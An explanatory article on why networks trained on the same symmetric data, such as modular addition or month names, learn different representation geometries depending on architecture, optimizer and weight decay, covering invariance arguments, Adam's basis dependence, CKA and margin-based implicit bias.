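# Why the same data symmetry gives different learned geometry across architectures and optimizers

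## Data symmetry, learned geometry and what it means for two networks to differ

A neural network turns an input into an output through intermediate steps, each of which produces a list of numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in space, with one coordinate per number. The points for all possible inputs form a shape, and the network's representation geometry consists of that shape and its position relative to the coordinate axes. This geometry often mirrors a regularity in the data. For example, language models represent the twelve months as points on a circle. But two networks can learn the same task from the same examples, perform equally well, and still have different geometries.

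Modular addition, the standard small example, means adding two whole numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p = 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small networks on sums with p = 59. Both networks reached full accuracy and placed the numbers 0 to 58 on circles, but the score of the correct answer varied with the gap between a and b in one network and hardly varied in the other. The paper attributed this difference to two algorithms, the Clock, which adds the angles of the two numbers, and the Pizza, which works from the midpoint between them. Later work disputes this explanation. Whichever explanation is right, the sums alone cannot account for the difference, because they were the same for both networks.

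### Symmetries of a task

A data symmetry is a transformation of inputs and outputs that leaves the task or the data distribution unchanged. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, formally require two conditions. The transformation g must leave the probability of every set of inputs unchanged, and the correct answer t(x) for an input x must transform with it, so that t(g·x) = g·t(x). A map that satisfies the second condition is called equivariant.

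In modular addition, the transformations are cyclic shifts. Shifting the first number by a and the second by b shifts the answer by a + b. For example, with p = 12, shifts of 1 and 2 turn 10 + 3 = 1 into 11 + 5 = 4. The shifts only reorder the p² possible sums, so the full table stays the same, but a training set that contains only part of the table has the symmetry only approximately.

Translation is the corresponding symmetry for images. If a photographed cat moves ten pixels to the left, the correct label is still "cat", so the output transformation leaves the label unchanged. When the task is to report the cat's position, the answer also moves ten pixels to the left. Photographs obey this symmetry imperfectly, because objects can fall off the edge of the frame and photographers tend to centre their subjects.

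### Embeddings, circles and frequency

Before a network can compute with a number or a word, it needs a vector for it. That vector is the embedding, and training adjusts its coordinates like any other part of the network. In modular addition the embeddings usually come out circular. As Zhong and colleagues write it, the embedding of a is approximately

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)),

in a suitably chosen plane, where k is a whole number, the frequency. It says how many times the circle winds round as a runs from 0 to p − 1.

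When p = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30° and the numbers are arranged as on a clock face. With k = 2, each step is 60°, so the numbers go round twice and 0 lands on the same point as 6. With k = 5, each step is 150° and all twelve numbers have separate places again, but their order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. When p is prime, as 59 is, no frequency k from 1 to p − 1 makes two numbers coincide.

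Networks often use several frequencies at once, and the embedding then traces a closed curve that winds around several circles. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives such a curve, a closed helix on a high-dimensional torus, from the commutativity and associativity of addition. The derivation applies only if the network has learned both properties, and it does not explain how training leads the network to learn them.

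Months are a naturally occurring case with p = 12. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) showed that how often two months occur together in text depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them, and derived circular embeddings from this. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the analysis on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia and found one circle of frequency 1 and another of frequency 2. The median step per month was 31° on the first and 66° on the second, compared with 30° and 60° under perfect symmetry.

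### The parts of a network and of its training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of any deep learning system: an architecture, a dataset, a task given as an error to minimise, and a learning rule together with the initial weights. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the network.

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and applies a nonlinear function to it. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, add attention. At each position in the input, attention takes a weighted average of vectors from several positions, with weights that normally depend on the vectors themselves. In constant attention, these weights are fixed. A transformer also has a residual stream, a running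 vector that every layer takes as input and adds its output to.

Gradient descent is the simplest learning rule. The gradient measures how the error changes with each weight, and the rule moves the weights a small step against it: θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, L is the error and η is the step size. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero. In its simplest form, it also multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step, so a weight that does nothing to reduce the error shrinks to almost nothing.

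For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and sets the step in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 0.03), gradient descent moves the first weight a hundred times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by the same amount. The size of Adam's step therefore depends on the coordinates in which the program stores the weights. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) centres its account of transformer activations on this dependence.

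Muon works on whole weight matrices. The documentation of Optax, a library of optimizers, says that Muon orthogonalizes the accumulated momentum, which is a running sum of past gradients. Jordan (2024), in the comments to the original code, describes this as replacing each update with the nearest orthogonal matrix. A matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and its singular values are the amounts of stretch. Muon turns an update UΣVᵀ into UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes all nonzero singular values equal. It approximates this with the Newton–Schulz iteration, a short series of matrix products.

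Each of these choices can make training favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Any such influence that doesn't come from the data is called inductive bias. The part that comes from the optimizer's dynamics, without an explicit penalty, is called implicit bias.

### Three ways for geometry to differ

**Shape.** At a single frequency k, the inputs a and b have angles θ_a and θ_b. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, derive two shapes that the first-layer pre-activations can form over all pairs (a, b). The torus has four coordinates, (cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b, sin θ_b), and so keeps a separate circle for each number. The disc has only two, (cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b), and these sums can be the same for different pairs. With p = 12 and k = 1, for example, (1, 7) and (2, 8) both land at the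 centre of the disc, although a + b is 8 for the first pair and 10 for the second. On the torus, the two pairs are separate points.

A simplex, in which every point is equally far from every other, is a more distant alternative. Neural collapse, a description of how classifiers arrange their classes late in training, predicts a simplex, but *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that modular addition yields a two-dimensional circle. A simplex of p points needs p − 1 dimensions, or 58 for p = 59, and it erases the cyclic order that the circle preserves.

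Networks that perform the same function can represent their inputs with different geometries. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth describe four ReLU neurons that encode a direction on a ring, with preferred directions 90° apart. A linear readout can still recover the direction exactly if all four preferred directions are rotated by the same angle. But the activation vectors for the four compass points are mutually perpendicular before the rotation, while neighbouring ones are 60° apart after a rotation of 45°. No rotation of the activation space maps one arrangement onto the other. The two codes differ only by a transformation in the data symmetry, so the symmetry cannot determine which one a network learns.

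Two networks can contain exactly the same circle in different orientations. It may lie in the plane of neurons 5 and 9, or at a slant across a thousand neurons. Orientation matters after a ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately, but it should not matter in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues explain that layers read from and write to the stream through linear maps, so one could rotate the stream, adjust the maps to compensate, and keep the same function. A feature in a random direction among d coordinates then contributes about 1/√d of its length to each.

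The axes form a privileged basis when features align with them more than they would with random directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term differently. It calls a basis privileged when there is an incentive for features to align with it, and notes that they often do not. The incentive comes from the architecture or the training, but one has to measure whether features actually align.

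**Linear readout.** A representation can contain information that is hard to extract with a linear readout. On the k = 1 circle with p = 12, each number has its own point, so its position determines whether it is even. But even and odd numbers alternate around the circle, so no straight line classifies more than seven of the twelve correctly. At frequency 6, the circle collapses to two opposite points, one for the even numbers and one for the odd, and a line separates them perfectly.

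In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) define the information in a representation relative to a family of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones. Usable information is how much access to the representation lowers the best prediction error that family can achieve, measured as cross-entropy. Two representations can differ for linear predictors but be equivalent for more flexible ones.

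A successful readout does not show that the network uses what the readout found. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, represents months on a circle. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that the model computes "six months after August" by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers.

### What each comparison tool detects

Since the measuring tools differ in what they ignore, a claim that two networks have "the same geometry" depends on the tool behind it.

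| Tool | Shape | Orientation to the axes | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | yes | not from the usual plots | no |
| Similarity indices that ignore rotation | yes | no | only indirectly |
| Linear probe | only indirectly | no | yes |
| Kurtosis | no | yes | no |

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most. They distinguish a disc from a torus because a disc's variance lies entirely in two components, while a torus's is split equally among four. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to the trained network's activations, and its accuracy measures what a linear readout can recover.

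The best-known index that ignores rotation is centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for comparing networks. Let X and Y hold the centered activations of two networks, one row per input. Linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating either network's activations leaves the value unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues also proved that an index that ignores every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as inputs.

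One argument for ignoring rotations when comparing representations assumes that the networks are trained by gradient descent. If the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, a fixed rotation of the activations does not change the distribution of training runs, so the final orientation is due to chance. The argument does not apply to Adam, because its steps depend on the coordinates. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) conclude that a measure should ignore exactly the transformations that one considers to leave a representation equivalent, and that these do not include rotation when features already align with fixed axes.

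Kurtosis depends on the choice of basis, which CKA ignores. It measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and equals 3 for a Gaussian. Here the sample is the coordinates of a single activation vector. A vector with one nonzero coordinate out of a thousand has a kurtosis near 1,000, and a random rotation reduces it to about 3. Elhage and colleagues note that a value above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out.

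Orientation can also be compared between models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired each neuron of one language model with the best-correlated neuron of another, then rotated the activations at random and repeated the matching. The average correlation on held-out sentences fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was small but occurred in all twelve pairs of models, and CKA would not have changed under the rotation.

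### Shared factors and contrasts

A factor that two networks share cannot by itself explain why they differ, though it can explain what they have in common.

The months illustrate the second half of the rule. Karkada and colleagues found the same circles in large language models and in word-embedding models, which are far simpler. Both kinds of model learn from text with the same symmetry, which is a good candidate for the cause. But the theory of Storan and colleagues determines the embeddings only up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection), so something other than the symmetry must determine how the circles are oriented.

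In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, on the same ordinary text. In both models, the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 had periodic patterns with peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A linear probe could recover a number's remainder after division by 10 from the transformer's embeddings but not from the LSTM's. The text may well explain the shared peaks, but it cannot alone explain why the probe worked on only one of the models.

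The data may leave several arrangements open while the architecture makes one of them more likely, in which case both are part of the explanation. Chance can also play a part, because two runs of the same program with different random initial weights can learn different arrangements. Showing that attention caused a difference between two networks therefore requires many runs with each form of attention, rather than a single pair.

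The explanation for a learned geometry therefore depends on which other geometry it is compared with. A linear probe can read remainders from the transformer's embeddings but not from the LSTM's, and the architecture explains that difference. Fu and colleagues also trained the same transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a randomly drawn one. The probe's accuracy then fell to chance, so the data explains the difference between the two transformers.

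The same distinction applies to the circles that networks learn for modular addition. The cyclic structure of the task plausibly explains part of why a network has a circle rather than a simplex, but it doesn't explain why the circle has frequency 17 rather than 3. For prime p, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns one circle into the other and leaves the table of sums intact. The frequency must therefore depend on the random initial weights or on which sums happened to be in the training set.

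## Theory: what the symmetry of the data and of the training procedure can settle

A network that learns a symmetric task need not be symmetric itself. For example, it may learn a circle of frequency 17 even though the table of sums favours no frequency. The data's symmetry constrains only the distribution of outcomes over many training runs, and only if the architecture, the initial weights and the update rule share that symmetry.

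### The invariance argument

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) gives the argument for any transformation g of the inputs, such as a rotation or a reordering of pixels. The argument requires three conditions.

1. Architecture: some transformation of the weights compensates for g. If W stands for the weights and τ(g)W for the transformed weights, the network with weights τ(g)W gives the input g·x the same output as the network with weights W gives x.
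2. Update rule: a training step from τ(g)W on the transformed data leads to the same place as a step from W on the original data followed by τ(g).
3. Initialization: W and τ(g)W are equally likely as starting weights.

Suppose one run starts from W on the original data, and a transformed run starts from τ(g)W on the transformed data. Because the update rule respects g, the weights of the transformed run remain τ(g) times those of the original run after every step. Because the architecture respects g, the transformed network processes g·x exactly as the original network processes x. The transformed run is also as likely on the transformed data as the original run is on the original data, since both starting points are equally likely. Training on transformed data therefore gives the same distribution of networks as training on the original data and transforming the results.

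The last step uses the data symmetry. If g maps the training set to itself, both runs use the same data, so a trained network and its transformed version are equally likely outcomes. In modular addition, g changes the answers as well as the inputs, so τ(g) must also rearrange the output weights, but the reasoning is the same. Li and colleagues remark that this reasoning extends to random batches of data and to adaptive optimizers, and *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2023) works out such an extension.

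Symmetry in the data and training procedure does not make an individual network symmetric. A run can end in an asymmetric solution as long as the transformed solution is equally likely. The average prediction over all possible runs still respects the symmetry. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves a result of this kind for ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, when the training data include randomly transformed copies of the examples.

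A symmetry built into the architecture is stronger, because it holds in every run. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, used a network that first adds the vectors of the two numbers, so it cannot give 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 different answers. When they trained it on 75% of the sums for p = 23, it first learned the training sums and their swapped copies, while it still failed on every other unseen sum.

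### Relabelling the numbers modulo 59

Suppose we multiply every number from 0 to 58 by the same whole number u, chosen from 1 to 58, and keep the remainder after division by 59. Every correct sum becomes another correct sum, because ua + ub = u(a + b). With u = 21, for example, 10 + 20 = 30 becomes 33 + 7 = 40. Since 59 is prime, no two numbers give the same remainder, so the multiplication only reorders them.

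To see what this does to a learned circle, give each number a the embedding that used to belong to ua, and relabel the output scores in the same way. The new network is exactly as accurate as the old one. Its embedding of a is

(cos(2πk(ua)/59), sin(2πk(ua)/59)),

a circle of frequency uk. With u = 21, frequency 17 becomes 357, which leaves a remainder of 3. Frequencies k and 59 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, so only 29 frequencies are distinct, and for any two of them some u turns one into the other.

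The usual training procedure respects this relabelling. A network for modular addition has one embedding vector and one output score per number, and the program draws the initial values for all the numbers from the same distribution. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) shows that gradient descent on a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives every input coordinate, respects all reorderings of the coordinates if the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution. The data allow far fewer reorderings. Of the 59! ways to reorder the numbers, only 58 × 59 = 3,422 preserve the table of sums when both inputs share one embedding. These are the multiplications by u, combined with shifts that change where a circle begins but not its frequency.

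So when the training data is the full table, each of the 29 frequencies is equally likely to appear in a trained network. If every run ended with three frequencies, each would appear in 3/29 of the runs, or about 10%.

But equal chances for single frequencies do not imply equal chances for combinations. There are 3,654 ways to choose three frequencies out of 29. Relabelling sorts them into 126 families of 29 sets each, and the symmetry guarantees equal probability only within a family. Zhong and colleagues examined a network whose three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the last of which is equivalent to 15. Multiplying by 7 turns this set into {1, 21, 13}, so the two sets are equally likely. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, however, belong to different families, and one could be a thousand times as likely as the other without violating the symmetry.

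One such relation between frequencies appeared in the same network, where each main circle had a weaker companion circle with twice its frequency. Pairs of numbers that are almost opposite each other on the main circle are close together on the companion. Relabelling turns frequencies k and 2k into uk and 2uk, which preserves the doubling, so the symmetry neither explains the companions nor rules them out. The symmetry also doesn't determine whether the learned geometry is a disc or a torus, because relabelling turns a disc of frequency k into a disc of frequency uk, never into a torus.

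### How a run comes to use particular frequencies

In simple networks, the initial weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. He et al. decomposed each neuron's random initial weights into all the possible frequencies and followed them during training. They describe a lottery in which every frequency grows, and the winner is usually one that starts with a large magnitude and well-matched phases in the input and output weights (the output phase should be twice the input phase). The winner's lead grows so quickly that the neuron ends up with a single frequency.

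*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, proves that each neuron's lottery is equally likely to end on any nonzero frequency if the network has two layers and squares its pre-activations, trains on the complete table, and starts with weight vectors uniformly distributed over a sphere. The proof covers modular addition and every other operation in which the order of the two elements does not matter and each element has an inverse.

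If neurons learn their frequencies independently, a wide network as a whole can recover the symmetry that each neuron breaks. In the experiments with p = 23, the network had 512 neurons, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared. If each neuron were equally likely to learn any of the 11, independently of the others, the probability that at least one frequency would be missing is below 10⁻²⁰. Under the same assumption, a network with 20 neurons would lack one or two frequencies on average.

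The number of frequencies nevertheless depends on more than width. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies for modulus n, which would be 29 for n = 59. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduced the number, which then grew only about as fast as the logarithm of n across many moduli. The table of sums has the same symmetry for all these networks, so that symmetry cannot determine the number of frequencies.

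The symmetry also does not determine how many neurons the network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) kept the data and the initial weights fixed for p = 31 and changed only the learning rule, which raised the effective number of neurons from about 154 to 254 out of 256.

### Gradient descent, Adam and the choice of axes

Update rules have symmetries of their own, whatever the data. A rule is rotation-equivariant if rotating the space of weights rotates the whole path of training and changes nothing else. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof that gradient descent has this property. Let f be the error as a function of the weights w, and let R be a rotation. In the rotated coordinates the weights are Rw and the gradient is R∇f(w), so one step leads to

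Rw − ηR∇f(w) = R(w − η∇f(w)),

which is the ordinary step, rotated.

Adam does not have this property, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 4). At the first step, Adam's two running averages, after the standard correction for starting at zero, equal this gradient and the square of each entry. Adam therefore divides 3 by √9 and 4 by √16 and moves in the direction −(1, 1), while gradient descent would move in the direction −(3, 4).

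If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, the gradient's coordinates become (5, 0) and Adam's step points along (1, 0), the direction of the gradient. In the original axes, this direction is (0.6, 0.8). It is about 8° from the step Adam takes without the rotation, which points along (1, 1) and is longer by a factor of √2.

In many dimensions the discrepancy can be much larger. If one of 10,000 gradient coordinates is large and the others are tiny but not zero, Adam's first step changes all the parameters by nearly the same amount. That step is more than 89° away from the gradient, but the angle would be zero if one of the axes pointed along the gradient.

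Adam respects reorderings and sign changes of the coordinates, but not general rotations. If (3, 4) becomes (4, 3), the two components of the step swap as well. If the first coordinate changes sign, so does the first component of the step. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) attributes the difference to Adam's squaring of each coordinate, which commutes with reordering and discards signs but does not commute with a general rotation. The paper also gives a general test for whether an update respects rotations, which Muon passes and Adam fails.

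In a fully connected network, these transformations of the weights correspond to transformations of the input. The first layer computes W₁x = (W₁R⁻¹)(Rx), so rotating the weights can compensate for rotating the data. Li and colleagues list the further requirements for each training rule. The table uses two common penalties on large weights, L2 (the sum of their squares) and L1 (the sum of their absolute values).

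| Training rule | Transformations of the input it respects | Initial first-layer weights | Permitted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, AdaGrad | reordering and sign flips | independent draws from one symmetric distribution | L1 or L2 |
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | all rotations and reflections | independent Gaussian draws | L2 |
| Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives | all invertible linear maps | all zero | none |

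The relabelling argument for p = 59 therefore covers Adam as well as gradient descent, because multiplication by u only reorders the numbers. In the residual stream, gradient descent from a rotation-symmetric start makes every orientation of a learned circle equally likely. With Adam, a feature is still as likely to align with coordinate 5 as with coordinate 900, but symmetry no longer guarantees that it is as likely to align with a diagonal direction as with an axis. Symmetry therefore allows Adam to favor the axes, but only further theory or an experiment can establish whether it does and how strongly.

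### What rotation symmetry costs in training examples

A symmetry of the training procedure can hurt learning when the task lacks that symmetry. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learner rotationally invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs together leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, is rotationally invariant with an L2 penalty but not with an L1 penalty. The weight vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) differ only by a rotation and have the same L2 penalty, 25, but their L1 penalties are 7 and 5. The L1 penalty thus favours weight vectors that lie along an axis.

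Ng considered tasks in which the label depends only on whether the first of n features exceeds a threshold. He proved that for any rotationally invariant learner, some task of this form requires a number of examples at least proportional to n/ε, where ε is the permitted error rate. With a good feature-selection method, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of n. A rotationally invariant learner cannot exploit the fact that the relevant direction is an axis, because it would do equally well if that direction were a mixture of all n features.

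In Ng's experiments with one relevant feature and 100 training examples, the error of L1-penalized logistic regression barely changed as the total number of features rose to 1,000. With the L2 penalty, the error rapidly approached 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Ng also classes neural networks trained by backpropagation as rotationally invariant, provided that their initial weights are drawn from a spherically symmetric distribution.

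Li and colleagues applied the same idea to network architecture. In their simplest example, each input has d coordinates, one of which is +1 or −1 while the rest are zero, and the label is the sign of the nonzero coordinate. A rotation-equivariant learner's predictions can depend on a test input only through its inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the test inputs have their nonzero coordinate in a position where every training input is zero. Their inner products with the training inputs are all zero, so the learner has no information about their signs and gets at least a quarter of all test inputs wrong on average.

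Their main result compares fully connected networks with convolutional ones, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the input. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with 2d coordinates, and the label indicates whether the first d coordinates have a larger sum of squares than the last d. Any rotation-equivariant learner needs at least on the order of d² examples to reach a certain fixed accuracy. Such learners include fully connected networks of any depth or width trained by gradient descent from Gaussian weights. A suitable two-layer convolutional network can reach the same accuracy with a number of examples that does not depend on d.

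The d² reflects the d(d − 1)/2 free angles of a rotation in d dimensions, since an equivariant learner that learns the task must also be able to learn its rotated versions. The convolutional network avoids this scaling because its few shared weights cannot compensate for an arbitrary rotation of the input, which violates the first condition of the invariance argument. A wide enough fully connected network could represent the same solution, so the gap comes from the architecture and the training rule together.

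This theorem does not cover fully connected networks trained with Adam, but that alone does not show that they learn from fewer examples. Li and colleagues therefore proved a separate bound for learners that respect only reorderings. In their task, a row of d pixels contains two bright ones, and the learner must tell whether they are adjacent or have one pixel between them. A learner that respects all reorderings has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, and needs at least d/10 examples to reach an expected error of 1/4. For d = 1,000 that is 100 examples, while a convolutional network needs only five to solve the task perfectly with probability at least 7/8.

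They also trained networks on 32 × 32 colour images, labelled by whether the first colour channel had a larger norm than the second. Convolutional networks did consistently better than fully connected ones on both random noise and photographs. These results show that the same data can lead to different solutions when the training procedures have different symmetries. They concern predictions, so they do not show what shape the hidden activations take.

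### Where the assumptions fail in practice

Most experiments on modular addition withhold part of the table to test generalization. For p = 59, multiplication by u divides the 3,480 sums other than 0 + 0 into 60 groups of 58. A training set is unchanged by every relabelling only if it contains all or none of each group, and a random split practically never does. Some frequencies may then fit the training sums slightly better than others.

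If a researcher trains a hundred networks on one fixed split and varies only the initial weights, some frequencies may appear too often because of the split. Drawing a new random split for each run gives the frequencies equal chances again, since every relabelled split is as likely as the original. For images, adding transformed copies of the training examples can restore a missing symmetry. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* notes that without such copies, training on asymmetric data will most likely not produce an equivariant model.

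The input encoding can also break the symmetry. The relabelling argument assumes that the numbers are interchangeable before training, as they are when each one switches on its own input. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) instead encoded the numbers for p = 20 as shifted copies of a pattern made of three cosine waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. This made the frequencies unequal without changing the sums, and the network learned them one after another, starting with the strongest.

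The distribution of initial weights need not be symmetric under rotation either. If a program draws each weight independently and uniformly from an interval around zero, the possible weight vectors fill a cube. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs maps the cube to itself, but most rotations do not. This initialization is symmetric enough for the relabelling argument, but it gives even gradient descent preferred directions. These may have little effect on the trained network.

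Computers round the numbers they store, and the rounding depends on the coordinates. Even reordering the coordinates can change the result slightly, because the sum of many rounded numbers can depend on the order of addition. Singh measured this effect by training pairs of transformers that started as the same function but whose attention weights differed by a rotation. For comparison, other pairs differed only by a perturbation of about 10⁻⁷. Under gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close together as the perturbed ones. Under Adam, the rotated pairs separated at the first step by about four orders of magnitude more than the perturbed pairs, so rounding is far too small to explain Adam's dependence on the axes.

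## Theory: which permitted solution the architecture, the optimizer and weight decay favour

A task's symmetry often permits several solutions. In modular addition, for example, it does not determine whether a network learns a disc or a torus, or how many frequencies it uses. Theories of implicit bias usually predict that training tends towards the solution that fits the data with the smallest weights, but the relevant measure of size depends on the architecture and the optimizer.

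### How a measure of size selects a solution

A linear classifier predicts the label +1 or −1 for an input x from the sign of β·x, where β is a weight vector. The data are separable if some β classifies every training example correctly, in which case many others usually do too. Lengthening such a β keeps reducing the common classification losses, which never reach zero. Training therefore lengthens β indefinitely, and the direction β settles into determines the classifier.

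The margin of β is the smallest value of y(β·x) over the training examples, where x is the input and y is its label. Doubling β doubles the margin, so margins are only comparable between vectors of the same size. The maximum-margin solution has the largest margin of any vector its size. Equivalently, it is the smallest vector with a margin of at least 1.

Suppose the only training example is x = (4, 1, −2, 1), with label +1. This input is the sum of a constant, (1, 1, 1, 1), and a cosine wave, (3, 0, −3, 0). Four measures of size give four different solutions. One of the measures uses Fourier coefficients, which are the amounts of each frequency in a vector.

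| Measure of size | Direction of the smallest β | Training that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | (4, 1, −2, 1), the input itself | gradient descent on a linear classifier |
| Largest absolute entry | (1, 1, −1, 1), the signs of the input | Adam on a linear classifier, under conditions given below |
| L1 norm | (1, 0, 0, 0), the largest coordinate | gradient descent on a two-layer diagonal linear network |
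| L1 norm of the Fourier coefficients | (1, 0, −1, 0), the wave | gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network |

### One set of functions, two architectures

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies networks without nonlinear functions. However many layers it has, such a network computes β·x for an input x and some vector β. In the paper's convolutional networks, each layer except the last slides one set of weights along its input, wrapping around at the end. Both the fully connected and the convolutional networks can represent every β, so any difference in the β they learn comes from training.

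The theorems concern gradient descent on separable data with an exponential loss. For almost all datasets and starting weights, a fully connected network of any depth converges to the L2 maximum-margin direction. A network with one convolutional layer and a fully connected output converges to the solution with the smallest L1 norm of Fourier coefficients, which tends to contain few frequencies. Adding convolutional layers strengthens this bias toward few frequencies, but the theorem then guarantees convergence only to a stationary point of the corresponding problem. All these results assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction.

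The difference arises because gradient descent favours a small sum of squared weights, and the two architectures need different weights to produce the same β. The simplest case is a diagonal network, in which two layers each have one weight per coordinate, so that β_d = u_d·v_d. Since u² + v² is at least 2|uv|, the squared weights that produce β must sum to at least 2‖β‖₁. Convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients in the same way, so the minimum sum for a convolutional network is twice the L1 norm of β's Fourier coefficients. In a two-layer fully connected network, the minimum is 2‖β‖₂.

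In the example above, the L2 solution is x/22 and the pure wave is (1, 0, −1, 0)/6, both with margin 1. The fully connected network needs a sum of squared weights of 0.43 for the L2 solution and 0.47 for the pure wave. The convolutional network needs 0.73 for the L2 solution and 0.67 for the pure wave. Weight decay therefore favours the L2 solution in the fully connected network and the pure wave in the convolutional one.

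In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020), fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks started from the same β but followed different paths under gradient descent.

Practical convolutional networks are nonlinear and have much narrower filters than the theorem assumes. Gunasekar and colleagues expect these networks to have a related preference for few frequencies, but do not prove it. The number of outputs also matters. They note that with several outputs, a two-layer fully connected network, unlike a direct linear classifier, should favour a small sum of singular values, and hence a low-rank matrix.

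### Why margin maximization produces waves in modular addition

The standard networks for modular addition contain no convolution, so their Fourier structure needs another explanation. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived it for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their pre-activations. The network gives each candidate answer c the score

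Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ(c),

where uᵢ(a) and vᵢ(b) are neuron i's input weights for the two numbers and wᵢ(c) is its output weight for c. The margin is the smallest gap, over the full table of sums, between the score of the correct answer and the highest wrong score. To measure the size of the network, the paper takes the L2 norm of each neuron's weights, adds the cubes of these norms and takes the cube root.

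The theorem applies to every prime p above 2 and to networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. In any maximum-margin network, the three weight vectors of each neuron are cosines of a single frequency, and the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron. For p = 59, there are 29 frequencies, and the theorem requires at least 232 neurons.

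A neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of three Fourier coefficients, one each from u, v and w. If the neuron's squared weights are split equally between two frequencies, each coefficient shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by 2√2. The two products then add up to only 71% of what a single frequency would contribute.

Using all frequencies gives a larger margin because the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. With one frequency k, the score of answer c is proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). For p = 59, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.994. If the network adds all 29 frequencies with equal strength, the correct answer scores 29 and every wrong answer scores −½. Under the chosen measure of size, the network can produce the same output with its weights spread over many neurons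 without increasing the total, because doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its share of the sum of cubes by eight.

The task permits both circular and non-circular solutions. Morwani and colleagues constructed a non-circular network with 2p² neurons, in which each pair of neurons detects one particular sum. It computes every sum correctly, but its weights are spread over all frequencies and its margin is lower than that of the circular solutions. The preference for a large margin therefore selects the circular ones.

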